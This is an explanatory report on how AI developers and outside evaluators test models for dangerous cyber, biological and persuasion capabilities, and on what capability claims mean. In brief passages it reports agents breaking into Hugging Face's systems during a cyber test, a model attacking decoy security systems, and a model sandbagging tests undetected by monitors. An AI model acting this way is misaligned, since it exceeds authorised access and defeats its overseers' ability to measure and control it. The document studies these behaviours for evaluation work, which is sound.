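# What it means to say an AI model can do something dangerous, and what evidence justifies saying so

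## Background: how AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computers or helping someone make a weapon. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and private organisations run some as well. The developer then publishes a system card, a report that describes the model's abilities, the tests used to assess them, and the safeguards against misuse (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of this approach. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) still cites it for the idea that such tests give regulators evidence for their decisions.

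OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release, so the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built and tested them. It also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

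The claim did not cause all of the delay, because OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model released two months earlier at "High", one level down, because in testing it could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets (software with extra layers of defence) by itself.

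### From threat model to release

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and where AI would help. In OpenAI's threat model for Astra, a malicious person might use the model to attack hardened systems, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The model could take such actions inside the company before release, so OpenAI's rules for a Critical model also cover its own laboratories. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also treated severe harm as a chain of steps and placed safeguards along it, so that an attacker who completes one step still fails at a later one.

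A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are called High and Critical. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it can help someone make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts who could develop a new one. The exact wording of a threshold matters because it determines what the tests have to show.

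The tests themselves yield evidence of five kinds:

- written tests, in which the model answers questions with known answers;
- tasks that the model carries out itself, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack on a test machine;
- trials with people, which compare those who have the model's help with those who do not, or measure whether the model changes an audience's mind;
- expert assessments, in which specialists probe the model or judge its work;
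- observed misuse, after the model or one like it has gone into use.

Someone then has to judge the results together, because no single score is enough. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks built on known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model could have seen those flaws in training. So OpenAI also had Astra try to attack a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel in a laboratory, supervised by experts who were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced working attacks on both. Irregular, a security company, ran separate tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI included that finding in its card and still concluded that Astra met the threshold. The two accounts can both be right, since OpenAI's experts gave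 the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, Irregular worked without public internet access, and the two companies may not have meant quite the same thing by "hardened".

Tests can also leave a judgement unsettled, neither ruling a capability in by showing that the model has reached the threshold nor ruling it out by showing that it has not. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. More than three weeks later, after further tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. In biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, but "with some uncertainty". Outside readers are sometimes unsure too. When OpenAI rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in biology, the blogger thezvi,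 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident that it didn't.

Developers choose safeguards based on that judgement, and they test the safeguards too. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. Astra also has automatic classifiers and a monitor that can halt a task. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, who can use it, and which abilities to restrict. OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricted its strongest cyber abilities. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

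Other organisations lay the process out in much the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes from a threat model through numbered claims to an overall assessment of risk. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework for developers that runs from identifying risks to mitigating them. METR does not present it as the state of the art, or as enough to make the risks acceptable. The framework puts the decision to accept a risk under a separate heading from the analysis of how large the risk is, a distinction that is easy to lose in a system card.

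### The model, the system and the version under test

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, Mythos 5.1 is open only to members of its trusted access programmes, and the difference between them is their safeguards. Both use the same model, meaning the trained network, but they are different systems. A system is the network together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, as people use it. "Fable 5.1 will not do this biology task" is therefore a statement about a system, and it does not show whether the network itself could do the task.

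Carro and colleagues make a related distinction in their guide to reading evaluations. They say a report should identify both what was tested (name, version, whether it has had further training) and the test conditions, such as the tools available, the settings and the computing budget. The conditions also include the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. OpenAI's experts ran Astra in Codex, the company's standard coding scaffold, at a very high setting for reasoning effort, so the resulting claim is about Astra in that setup. Someone who types a question into a chat window uses the same model with much less access to tools and a much smaller computing budget.

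Refusals also make results harder to interpret, because if a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it knew the answer. Developers therefore test a safeguards-off version, a copy without refusals or filters, which they often call "helpful-only". SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received such a copy of Astra, along with the ordinary pre-release copy and two versions with safeguards on. For its written tests, it used the ordinary copy and left out the questions that the model refused. This is a weaker remedy than testing the safeguards-off version, because if a model mostly refuses the hardest or most hazardous questions, the score is for an easier test than the one SecureBio set.

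Testing a copy of a model with its safeguards off can also show whether refusals caused a poor result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has the model predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI treated 9.40 as the threshold that would indicate a Critical capability. The ordinary Astra scored 13.13 and a helpful-only model scored 12.58. Refusals can't account for Astra's shortfall, because a model without them missed the threshold by nearly as much.

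A test result obtained with safeguards off estimates what a person could get from the model if every safeguard failed or if someone stole the model itself. It provides little evidence about what an ordinary user could get under normal conditions.

### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model is able to do. For example, Astra reached the goal that the experts set for its attack on the hardened browser.

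Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same cyber test and planted decoys around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. A more capable model can evidently have a lower propensity for this behavior, though Astra's result warrants some caution. OpenAI later added a note to the card saying that the absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should take account of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

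OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had been pushing the model to evade its monitors, so the finding is about what Astra is able to do. Whether it would do the same without being pushed is a separate question that requires separate evidence.

Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends on the model, who has access to it, which safeguards hold, and how well the targets defend themselves. A model that can exploit flaws in a browser poses little risk in a sealed laboratory where the browser's own engineers use it to find and repair them. Estimates of risk can also rise without any gain in ability. In the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against its developer's intentions from "very low" to "low". It did so because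 recent incidents during cyber tests had left it less certain how its models behave.

### Three domains, three routes to harm

In biology, a model can explain and advise, but a person still has to obtain materials and make an experiment work in the lab. Evaluators therefore want to know how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In cybersecurity, the model can perform the harmful act itself, and a tester can watch it do so on an isolated machine. In persuasion, a text can seem compelling to its author and to an expert yet change nobody's mind, so the only way to find out whether it works is to measure what people believe or do after reading it. Together, these three domains cover most of the ways that evidence about a model can fall short of evidence about harm.

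Developers do not give equal standing to persuasion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports assessments of all three, with persuasion covered under "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has categories for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), but not persuasion. Anthropic is somewhere in between. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test that had a helpful-only version of the model plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, but reports the result separately from the evaluations tied to the company's main safety policy. A worrying result on persuasion is therefore less likely to trigger a formal obligation than one on hacking.

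### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing for dangerous capabilities themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. The developer has the network, can produce a copy without safeguards, and can test during training, while there is still time to make changes. It also has a commercial interest in the results, which is the main argument for letting outsiders examine the model.

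The United Kingdom was early among governments in testing AI models. Its AI Security Institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI lists the institute as one of Astra's outside evaluators, for alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and for how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The institute's American counterpart, long known as CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has produced a test of 600 chemistry questions with Scale AI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the makers keep the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. In August 2026, the White House completed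 a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not compare the framework with what the companies do.

Private evaluators such as SecureBio and Irregular test particular models, usually before release, on terms that vary. SecureBio had access to four versions of Astra and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production filters off. Irregular used its own test suites and published its own account, so readers can check the developer's summary against it. The two agree on the important limit, which is that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

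Outside testers have only recently begun to get deeper access to AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, they may get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and the researchers responsible. This is far more access than testers have when they receive a finished model and limited time to test it. But the four will use it to study alignment and monitoring, and none of the assignments ITPro describes tests what OpenAI's models can do in biology or cyber.

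## What it means to say that a model can do something

What a capability claim means depends on the sense of "can". Someone who has never played darts can hit the bullseye in the sense that it is possible. A professional can hit it in the sense that she usually does when she aims for it, and a gifted junior can in the sense that he usually would after a few months of coaching. When OpenAI writes that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, the reader needs to know which sense OpenAI means.

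The definitions that AI researchers use don't settle what it means to say a model can do something. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them, so the definition itself relies on the word "can". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. That ties each claim to specific conditions, but someone still has to choose the protocol and decide how much success is enough.

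### The conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model is capable of X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They reach this definition by starting with a naive test and fixing its faults one at a time.

Before any test, someone has to decide what doing X amounts to. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester could hand him vases and check his verdicts, or ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. Either way the tester needs a supply of test cases and a rule for what counts as success. If the vases come from another dynasty, Kevin's verdicts bear on his skill with Ming vases only as far as the two kinds are alike. (This is the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures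 the ability it is supposed to measure.)

To count as able to do something, a model has to succeed reliably over a range of cases. One success under one set of conditions is not enough, because it could be luck. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has some tiny chance of producing any text, including a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), yet nobody would say that it can write exploits.

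The naive test also wrongly counts every failure as a lack of ability. Kevin may misjudge a vase because the room is dark, even though he still has the skill. Harding and Sharadin therefore separate competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). The two often differ widely in language models, since the wording of a request, a few worked examples or a different way of selecting the output can all change the score.

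Some test designers build a similar gap into their mathematics. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability borrowed from human testing, describes statistical models in which a test-taker who has the skills a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. A test-taker without them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. A right answer then favours having the skills over lacking them by a factor of (1 − *s*)/*g*, and a wrong answer favours lacking them by (1 − *g*)/*s*. If even a skilled AI model slips half the time on a hard exploit, and an unskilled one succeeds once in a thousand tries, one success favours skill by 500 to 1, while one failure counts against it by only about 2 to 1. A success is much weaker evidence on a four-option written question, where *g* is 25%. According to the paper, these theories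 describe people and need adapting before they are applied to AI.

Harding and Sharadin think AI researchers work with a definition that allows for poor conditions, in which a model can do X if there are some conditions where it reliably does X. They object that a model could still meet this definition by coincidence. Kevin might identify the forgeries only because he has memorised these particular vases and their labels, or because he is sorting worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, if a user tells a model to answer every question with 57 and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the right answer is no evidence that the model can add.

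Both kinds of coincidence have occurred in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well on judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by accepting conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had memorised most of a public dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to test its causal reasoning. OpenAI's warning about Astra's ExploitBench score concerns the same problem.

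The full analysis also fixes this fault. For a chosen way of testing X, a model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which this holds reliably across the test cases: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at doing X, the output succeeds at X.

### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean being "directed at doing X", and they don't claim that the model has intentions. Under their behavioural test, a model is trying to do X if its output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

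In the addition example, the answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if "what is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part of the test because it outputs 57 for every sum. The answers don't have to be right to pass, because a model that adds badly is still trying to add, and its mistakes are evidence against its ability to add.

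Exploit writing is harder to test this way. The tester could repair the flaw and see whether the model changes its approach, or rename the program's variables and see whether the model keeps the same approach. But two good exploits for the same flaw may have almost no code in common, so the tester has to compare what they do. Harding and Sharadin concede similar limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. It is also unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out a memorised answer. Finally, behavioural tests can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs, so some cases may require examining the computation inside the model.

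Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure follows from the definition. The tester runs many cases under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts at X, including refusals, and works out how often the rest succeeded. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. SecureBio handled refusals in roughly this way when it left out the biology questions that Astra refused. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the tester discards more outputs, especially if the model attempts only a narrow range of cases.

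The rate at which a model does X is the rate at which it attempts X multiplied by the rate at which its attempts succeed. Suppose a model attempts 10% of harmful requests and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. Its overall rate is 8%, but anyone who finds a way past the refusals has a model that succeeds 80% of the time, provided that the requests it refused were no harder than the ones it attempted. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly lowers the attempt rate and leaves the success rate unchanged. One of their reasons is that a little further training easily undoes it. Asking a model to reason step by step raises the success rate without making attempts more common. Astra's refusal rate on forbidden cyber requests therefore shows how often it declined to try, but not how good its attempts would have been.

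A coincidental success matters for some uses and not others. Kevin could work for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised. Similarly, a model that only repeats published attacks lacks the ability to develop new ones, but it may still be useful to a criminal whose targets never install updates.

### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of word fragments and gives every possible next fragment a score. To get readable text from it, engineers have to add a procedure that cuts text into fragments and another that uses the scores to choose the next fragment. A commercial product then adds its own instructions, filters and tools.

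Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and treat everything else as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, which they adopt because researchers vary these conditions from test to test but still call the thing they test by the same name. By the same reasoning, anything that stays fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model, and a scaffold that chains many model calls in complex ways may amount to a new model.

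Under this convention, "the model can do X" is true if the model does X reliably under at least one set of conditions. "The system can do X" is a narrower claim, because the developer has fixed most of the conditions and an ordinary user can vary little besides the wording of a request. Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the general ability to serve even when miles from any court, but has the specific ability only when standing at the line with a racquet and ball.

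Harding and Sharadin distinguish "M can do X" from "a person can do X using M", and neither implies the other. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it itself, for instance if they can spot the one wrong line in its attempt. A model may also give a correct laboratory plan to someone who lacks the equipment, or who can't tell that plan from the three faulty ones it gave earlier. Harding and Sharadin leave the theory of user ability to another paper, so the conditional analysis covers only the first claim. Evaluators want to know about both, and for biology the second matters more, because a person has to carry out the harmful act.

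Claims about what users can do with a model, unlike claims about the model itself, also need a comparison with what the same users can do without it. "An expert virologist can do X using M" may be true only because she could already do X. The difference between what users can do with and without the model is called uplift, and it is what makes the claim informative.

### Objections to the analysis

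In its simplest form, the attempt to explain ability through trying holds that a person can do X if and only if she would do X if she tried. Such attempts go back to Hume, and most philosophers had given them up by the early 1970s, according to Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. The account is attractive because being able to do something requires more than the mere possibility of doing it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. She might hit it, but few listeners would agree that she is able to. Saying that someone is able to do something comes close to guaranteeing that she will do it if she tries.

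The best-known objection to this conditional analysis of ability comes from Keith Lehrer, and Roderick Chisholm raised a similar one, both in the 1960s. Suppose Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy. If he tried to take a piece from a bowl of it, he would succeed, but his aversion makes him unable to try. The conditional is true of him, but he can't take the candy.

Harding and Sharadin accept that this carries over to models. If safety training were so thorough that no prompt ever got a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. To deal with such cases, they borrow an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, who hold that a person can do X if some action is "practically available" to her and she would do X if she tried that action. Harding and Sharadin suggest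 that an action is available to a text-producing model to the degree that the model is likely to produce text that performs it. A behaviour that never appears under any conditions is therefore not available. No developer has shown that its safety training works this well, so the perfectly trained model is still hypothetical.

Kittle argues that the amendment fails for people. If Larry doesn't know that he has the aversion, he can weigh up the candy and decide in favour of it. The action is then available to him on the account of Mandelkern and colleagues, but he still can't try. Kittle also argues that these theories are circular. They treat trying to act as acting under another description, so asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question. Any adequate answer would already be a theory of ability, which would make the conditional unnecessary.

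Only part of this is a problem for an evaluator. A tester can count how often a model attempts a task, which she could not do with Larry's deliberations. But her count covers only the prompts and tools she thought to use. A prompt that nobody has thought of can have the opposite effect to Larry's undiscovered aversion, bringing out attempts where she had found none. The analysis is still useful for organising measurements, although a philosopher who wants to define ability without presupposing it has good reason to reject it.

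The simple conditional also fails when an ability is masked, meaning that something blocks its exercise but leaves the ability intact. An excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair would fail if he tried to swim, so the conditional wrongly implies that he can't swim. Some philosophers instead treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view has some of the same problems. The analysis for models handles masks better because it requires success under some conditions, which need not be the actual ones. If a filter blocked every harmful output, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model kept its general ability but that the model and filter together lacked it.

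Kittle objects that many things that "can" do something are unable to try, but this has less force against Harding and Sharadin. An asteroid can cause a mass extinction and a lift can carry a heavy load, though neither tries to. Such examples would be fatal to a theory of every use of "can", but Harding and Sharadin don't offer one, and their notion of trying doesn't require a mind. In the seminar notes *Week 3*, Mandelkern (2024) mentions a proposal to replace trying with "test conditions" when the subject is not an agent. A capability evaluation supplies such conditions.

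The objection about normal conditions matters most for AI. Mandelkern and colleagues hold that a claim about general ability is about what happens in normal circumstances. Kittle responds with the example of Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while heavy metal is playing, and Marty, who can do it only to classical music. No single set of normal conditions suits both. People also sometimes ask about abnormal conditions on purpose, as when an officer asks whether a bridge will hold a company marching in step.

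Models often need different conditions to perform well, and a scaffold that one needs may hamper another. For this reason, Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to know what happens when the safeguards are off and a determined user has a large budget. Kittle argues that the speaker's intentions determine which conditions a claim is about. Readers of a system card can't check what the developer had in mind, so the developer has to write the conditions down.

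### Three readings of "can"

Even with the conditions fixed, a claim that a model can do X has at least three readings:

- it succeeds at least once in some number of attempts;
- it succeeds reliably, at or above a stated rate;
- it would succeed after further training that the person in question could afford.

How far apart the first two can lie is clear from METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Asking for 80% success instead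 of 50% shortened the tasks that the model "can do" by a factor of almost eleven. (The horizon is an average over tasks, so a 50% rate may mean that the model always completes half the tasks of that length and never completes the others.)

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 5% success rate gives a 92% chance over 50 attempts. So a model that fails 19 times out of 20 can be dangerous if the attacker can afford 50 runs and recognise one that worked, and if failures have no other consequences for the attacker.

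Mandelkern's notes contain a case that fits this last condition. Lucie faces 100 buttons, one of which disarms a bomb while the other 99 set it off. She is able to disarm the bomb in the sense that she is able to press the right button, but in another sense she is not, because she doesn't know which one it is. If a model writes one working exploit in 100 attempts, its user may not know which one works either, but he can run all 100 on his own machine and keep the one that does. Against a live target with alert defenders, he is closer to Lucie's position, because the early failures may give him away.

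A laboratory project that lasts months requires reliability, because many steps must all succeed and a wrong answer may go unnoticed for weeks. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, and nobody can detect and repeat a failed one, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The real odds are better because people do notice some failures and repeat the work, but each repetition takes time and materials. A model that is occasionally brilliant is much less useful here than one that is usually right, and a novice may not be able to tell when the model is wrong.

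The reading that allows further training suits a threat model in which someone has the network itself, because they stole it or because the developer published it. It hardly matters for someone who has only a chat window. On the convention above, further training produces a new model, so strictly the old model never had the new one's ability. Harding and Sharadin add that if the further training takes very little computing compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. A claim of this kind has to state the training budget, because almost any large network could learn almost anything with enough training. An individual could afford a few hundred dollars' worth, while a state could afford far more.

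Saying that a model cannot do something is also ambiguous. Mandelkern points out that "I cannot hit the bullseye" seems to mean that I will miss if I try, not just that I may miss. A developer who finds a 10% success rate and writes that the model "cannot" do the task has denied only that it succeeds reliably, but many readers will think it always fails. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by distinguishing claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. At 10% the capability is partly present, and whether that is worrying depends on who can retry the task.

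Tense can mislead in a similar way. Boylan and Schultheis observe in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" normally implies that he lifted it. "Luc is able to lift it" doesn't imply that he has. When a tester writes that a model "was able to" exploit a browser, the tester is reporting one success, whereas "the model is able to exploit browsers" needs more evidence because it predicts success on other browsers and occasions.

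### A full capability claim

"The model can develop exploits" leaves almost all of this open. A full claim names seven things: the system, the range of tasks, the criterion of success, the success rate, the budget, the human help, and the baseline for comparison. Here is the same claim written out for an imaginary model, with invented numbers:

> The March version of the model, with refusals and filters off, works in a scaffold that gives it a command line and a debugger but no internet access. It develops exploits for memory flaws in widely used open-source programs with their standard defences on. The test covers 40 such flaws, all of which became public after the model's training cutoff. Each attempt can use up to eight hours and $200 of computing, with no human help after the opening instruction. An exploit counts as a success if it takes control of the program on a clean test machine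 three times in a row. The model succeeds in 30% of single attempts, and at least once in ten attempts on 22 of the 40 flaws. Professional exploit developers, with the same tools and 40 hours for each flaw, succeed on 26 of the 40.

The success rate per attempt is not enough to predict how many flaws the model can crack by retrying. If every attempt on every flaw had an independent 30% chance, ten attempts would crack about 97% of the flaws, or 39 out of 40. The model cracked 22. Retrying helped much less than it would have under that assumption because some flaws seem to be beyond the model however often it tries. The total of 22 matters to an attacker who wants any way in, but an attacker who needs a way into a particular program also needs to know which flaws the model can crack.

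The range of tasks therefore matters as much as the success rate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) holds that a score qualifies as a capability only if the evaluation accounts for the tasks' demands or difficulty. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends grouping test items by task type and conditions, and treating the model's consistent pattern within a group as the capability. If all 22 successes involve one type of flaw, the claim should name that type. In Kittle's everyday example, being able to drive a minibus, to drive it along narrow icy roads, and to drive it along them one-handed are different abilities, and a speaker can add as much detail as the occasion needs.

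Changing any of the other parts also changes the claim. If crashing the program counted as success, the success rate would probably rise, but the model would be no more dangerous. If an expert could suggest which part of the code to look at, the result would show what the expert and the model can do together. If a free tool already succeeded on 35 of the 40 flaws, the model would add little to what attackers can already do, at least on flaws of this kind. OpenAI's account of Astra's browser attack specifies several of these parts, including the scaffold and the limits on human help.

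The corresponding claim about people needs a separate trial, because its figures can't be derived from the 30%. An example might be: "Programmers with two years' experience and no security training, using the released system for one week, develop a working exploit for 9 of the 40 flaws, compared with 2 for similar programmers with only internet access." In this claim, the system has its safeguards on, people do part of the work, and their results are compared with those of similar people who don't have the system.

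## Written tests of biological knowledge and whether they measure the capability

Testing what people can do in biology with a model's help requires a trial with human participants, which is slow and expensive. A written test is cheap, a computer can grade it, and developers can reuse it for every new model, so such tests supply much of the published evidence. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed developers' reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

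Models now score very high on written tests of biological knowledge. Several have outscored every expert who took the best-known virology test. But Anthropic, which has published many such scores, says it is still hard to tell from them how much a model would help someone attempting a real attack.

### The tests and how they work

The oldest of the widely used tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Researchers built it to help with "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Ho and Berg think many of its questions read like a science quiz. By mid-2025 the leading models had largely saturated WMDP, leaving their scores little room to rise, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

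LAB-Bench comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science. It tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant, and developers mostly use four of its parts: reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences, and planning molecular cloning. For the protocol questions, FutureHouse put errors into published protocols and had the model find them. Ho and Berg object that nobody knows how closely these errors resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory. A person with bad intentions could also look up the correct protocol.

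The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and closer to practical work. According to SecureBio, which built it, the test has 322 questions, many with images, on how to isolate viruses, grow them in cell culture, alter their genes, and work out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both research and misuse, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. Many questions depend on tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up but rarely write down. In the format SecureBio recommends, the test-taker must select all the correct statements from a list and none of the others.

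SecureBio has since added three tests without images. One covers the everyday methods of molecular biology, and another covers human pathogens that SecureBio's experts consider especially open to misuse. The third, World Class Bio, has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A grader checks each answer against a list of things it must and must not contain.

Anthropic's reports also include two "long-form virology tasks", which it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model has to plan a whole process for acquiring a pathogen, including the workflow and the laboratory protocols, rather than answer separate questions. Anthropic set 0.8 as the score at which a model needs its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one of the tasks, but this is a "pass@5" score, which gives credit if at least one of five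 attempts passes. If every part of the task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that passed 38% of the time would score about 0.91, and one that passed 28% of the time would reach the threshold. As with retried exploits, such a score matters only if the user can recognise which attempt worked.

Other tests simulate laboratory work on a computer. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models wrote code for a laboratory robot and designed DNA fragments that had to fit together. Every model beat the median expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task in every run, and Opus 4.6 did so on the fragment task. SecureBio describes these as proxy tasks for one part of the process of carrying out an attack, so even a perfect score leaves most of that process untested.

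### How models score against experts

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access and questions from their own sub-areas. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes Claude going from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic's Risk Report gave Opus 4.6 a score of 48.3%, but reported the figure only "to measure trend" because all of Anthropic's models beat the experts.

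Scores have kept rising since then. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol outside the Codex scaffold. The highest figure is 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, reported in *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for that model.

| Test-taker | Score on the virology test | Source |
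|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own sub-areas | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39.7% | Anthropic |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | Ho and Berg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | *Section 2* |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because different organisations ran the test with different settings. Some published scores do not belong in such a table. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results only for the questions without images, and it counts 279 questions in the full test, while SecureBio counts 322.

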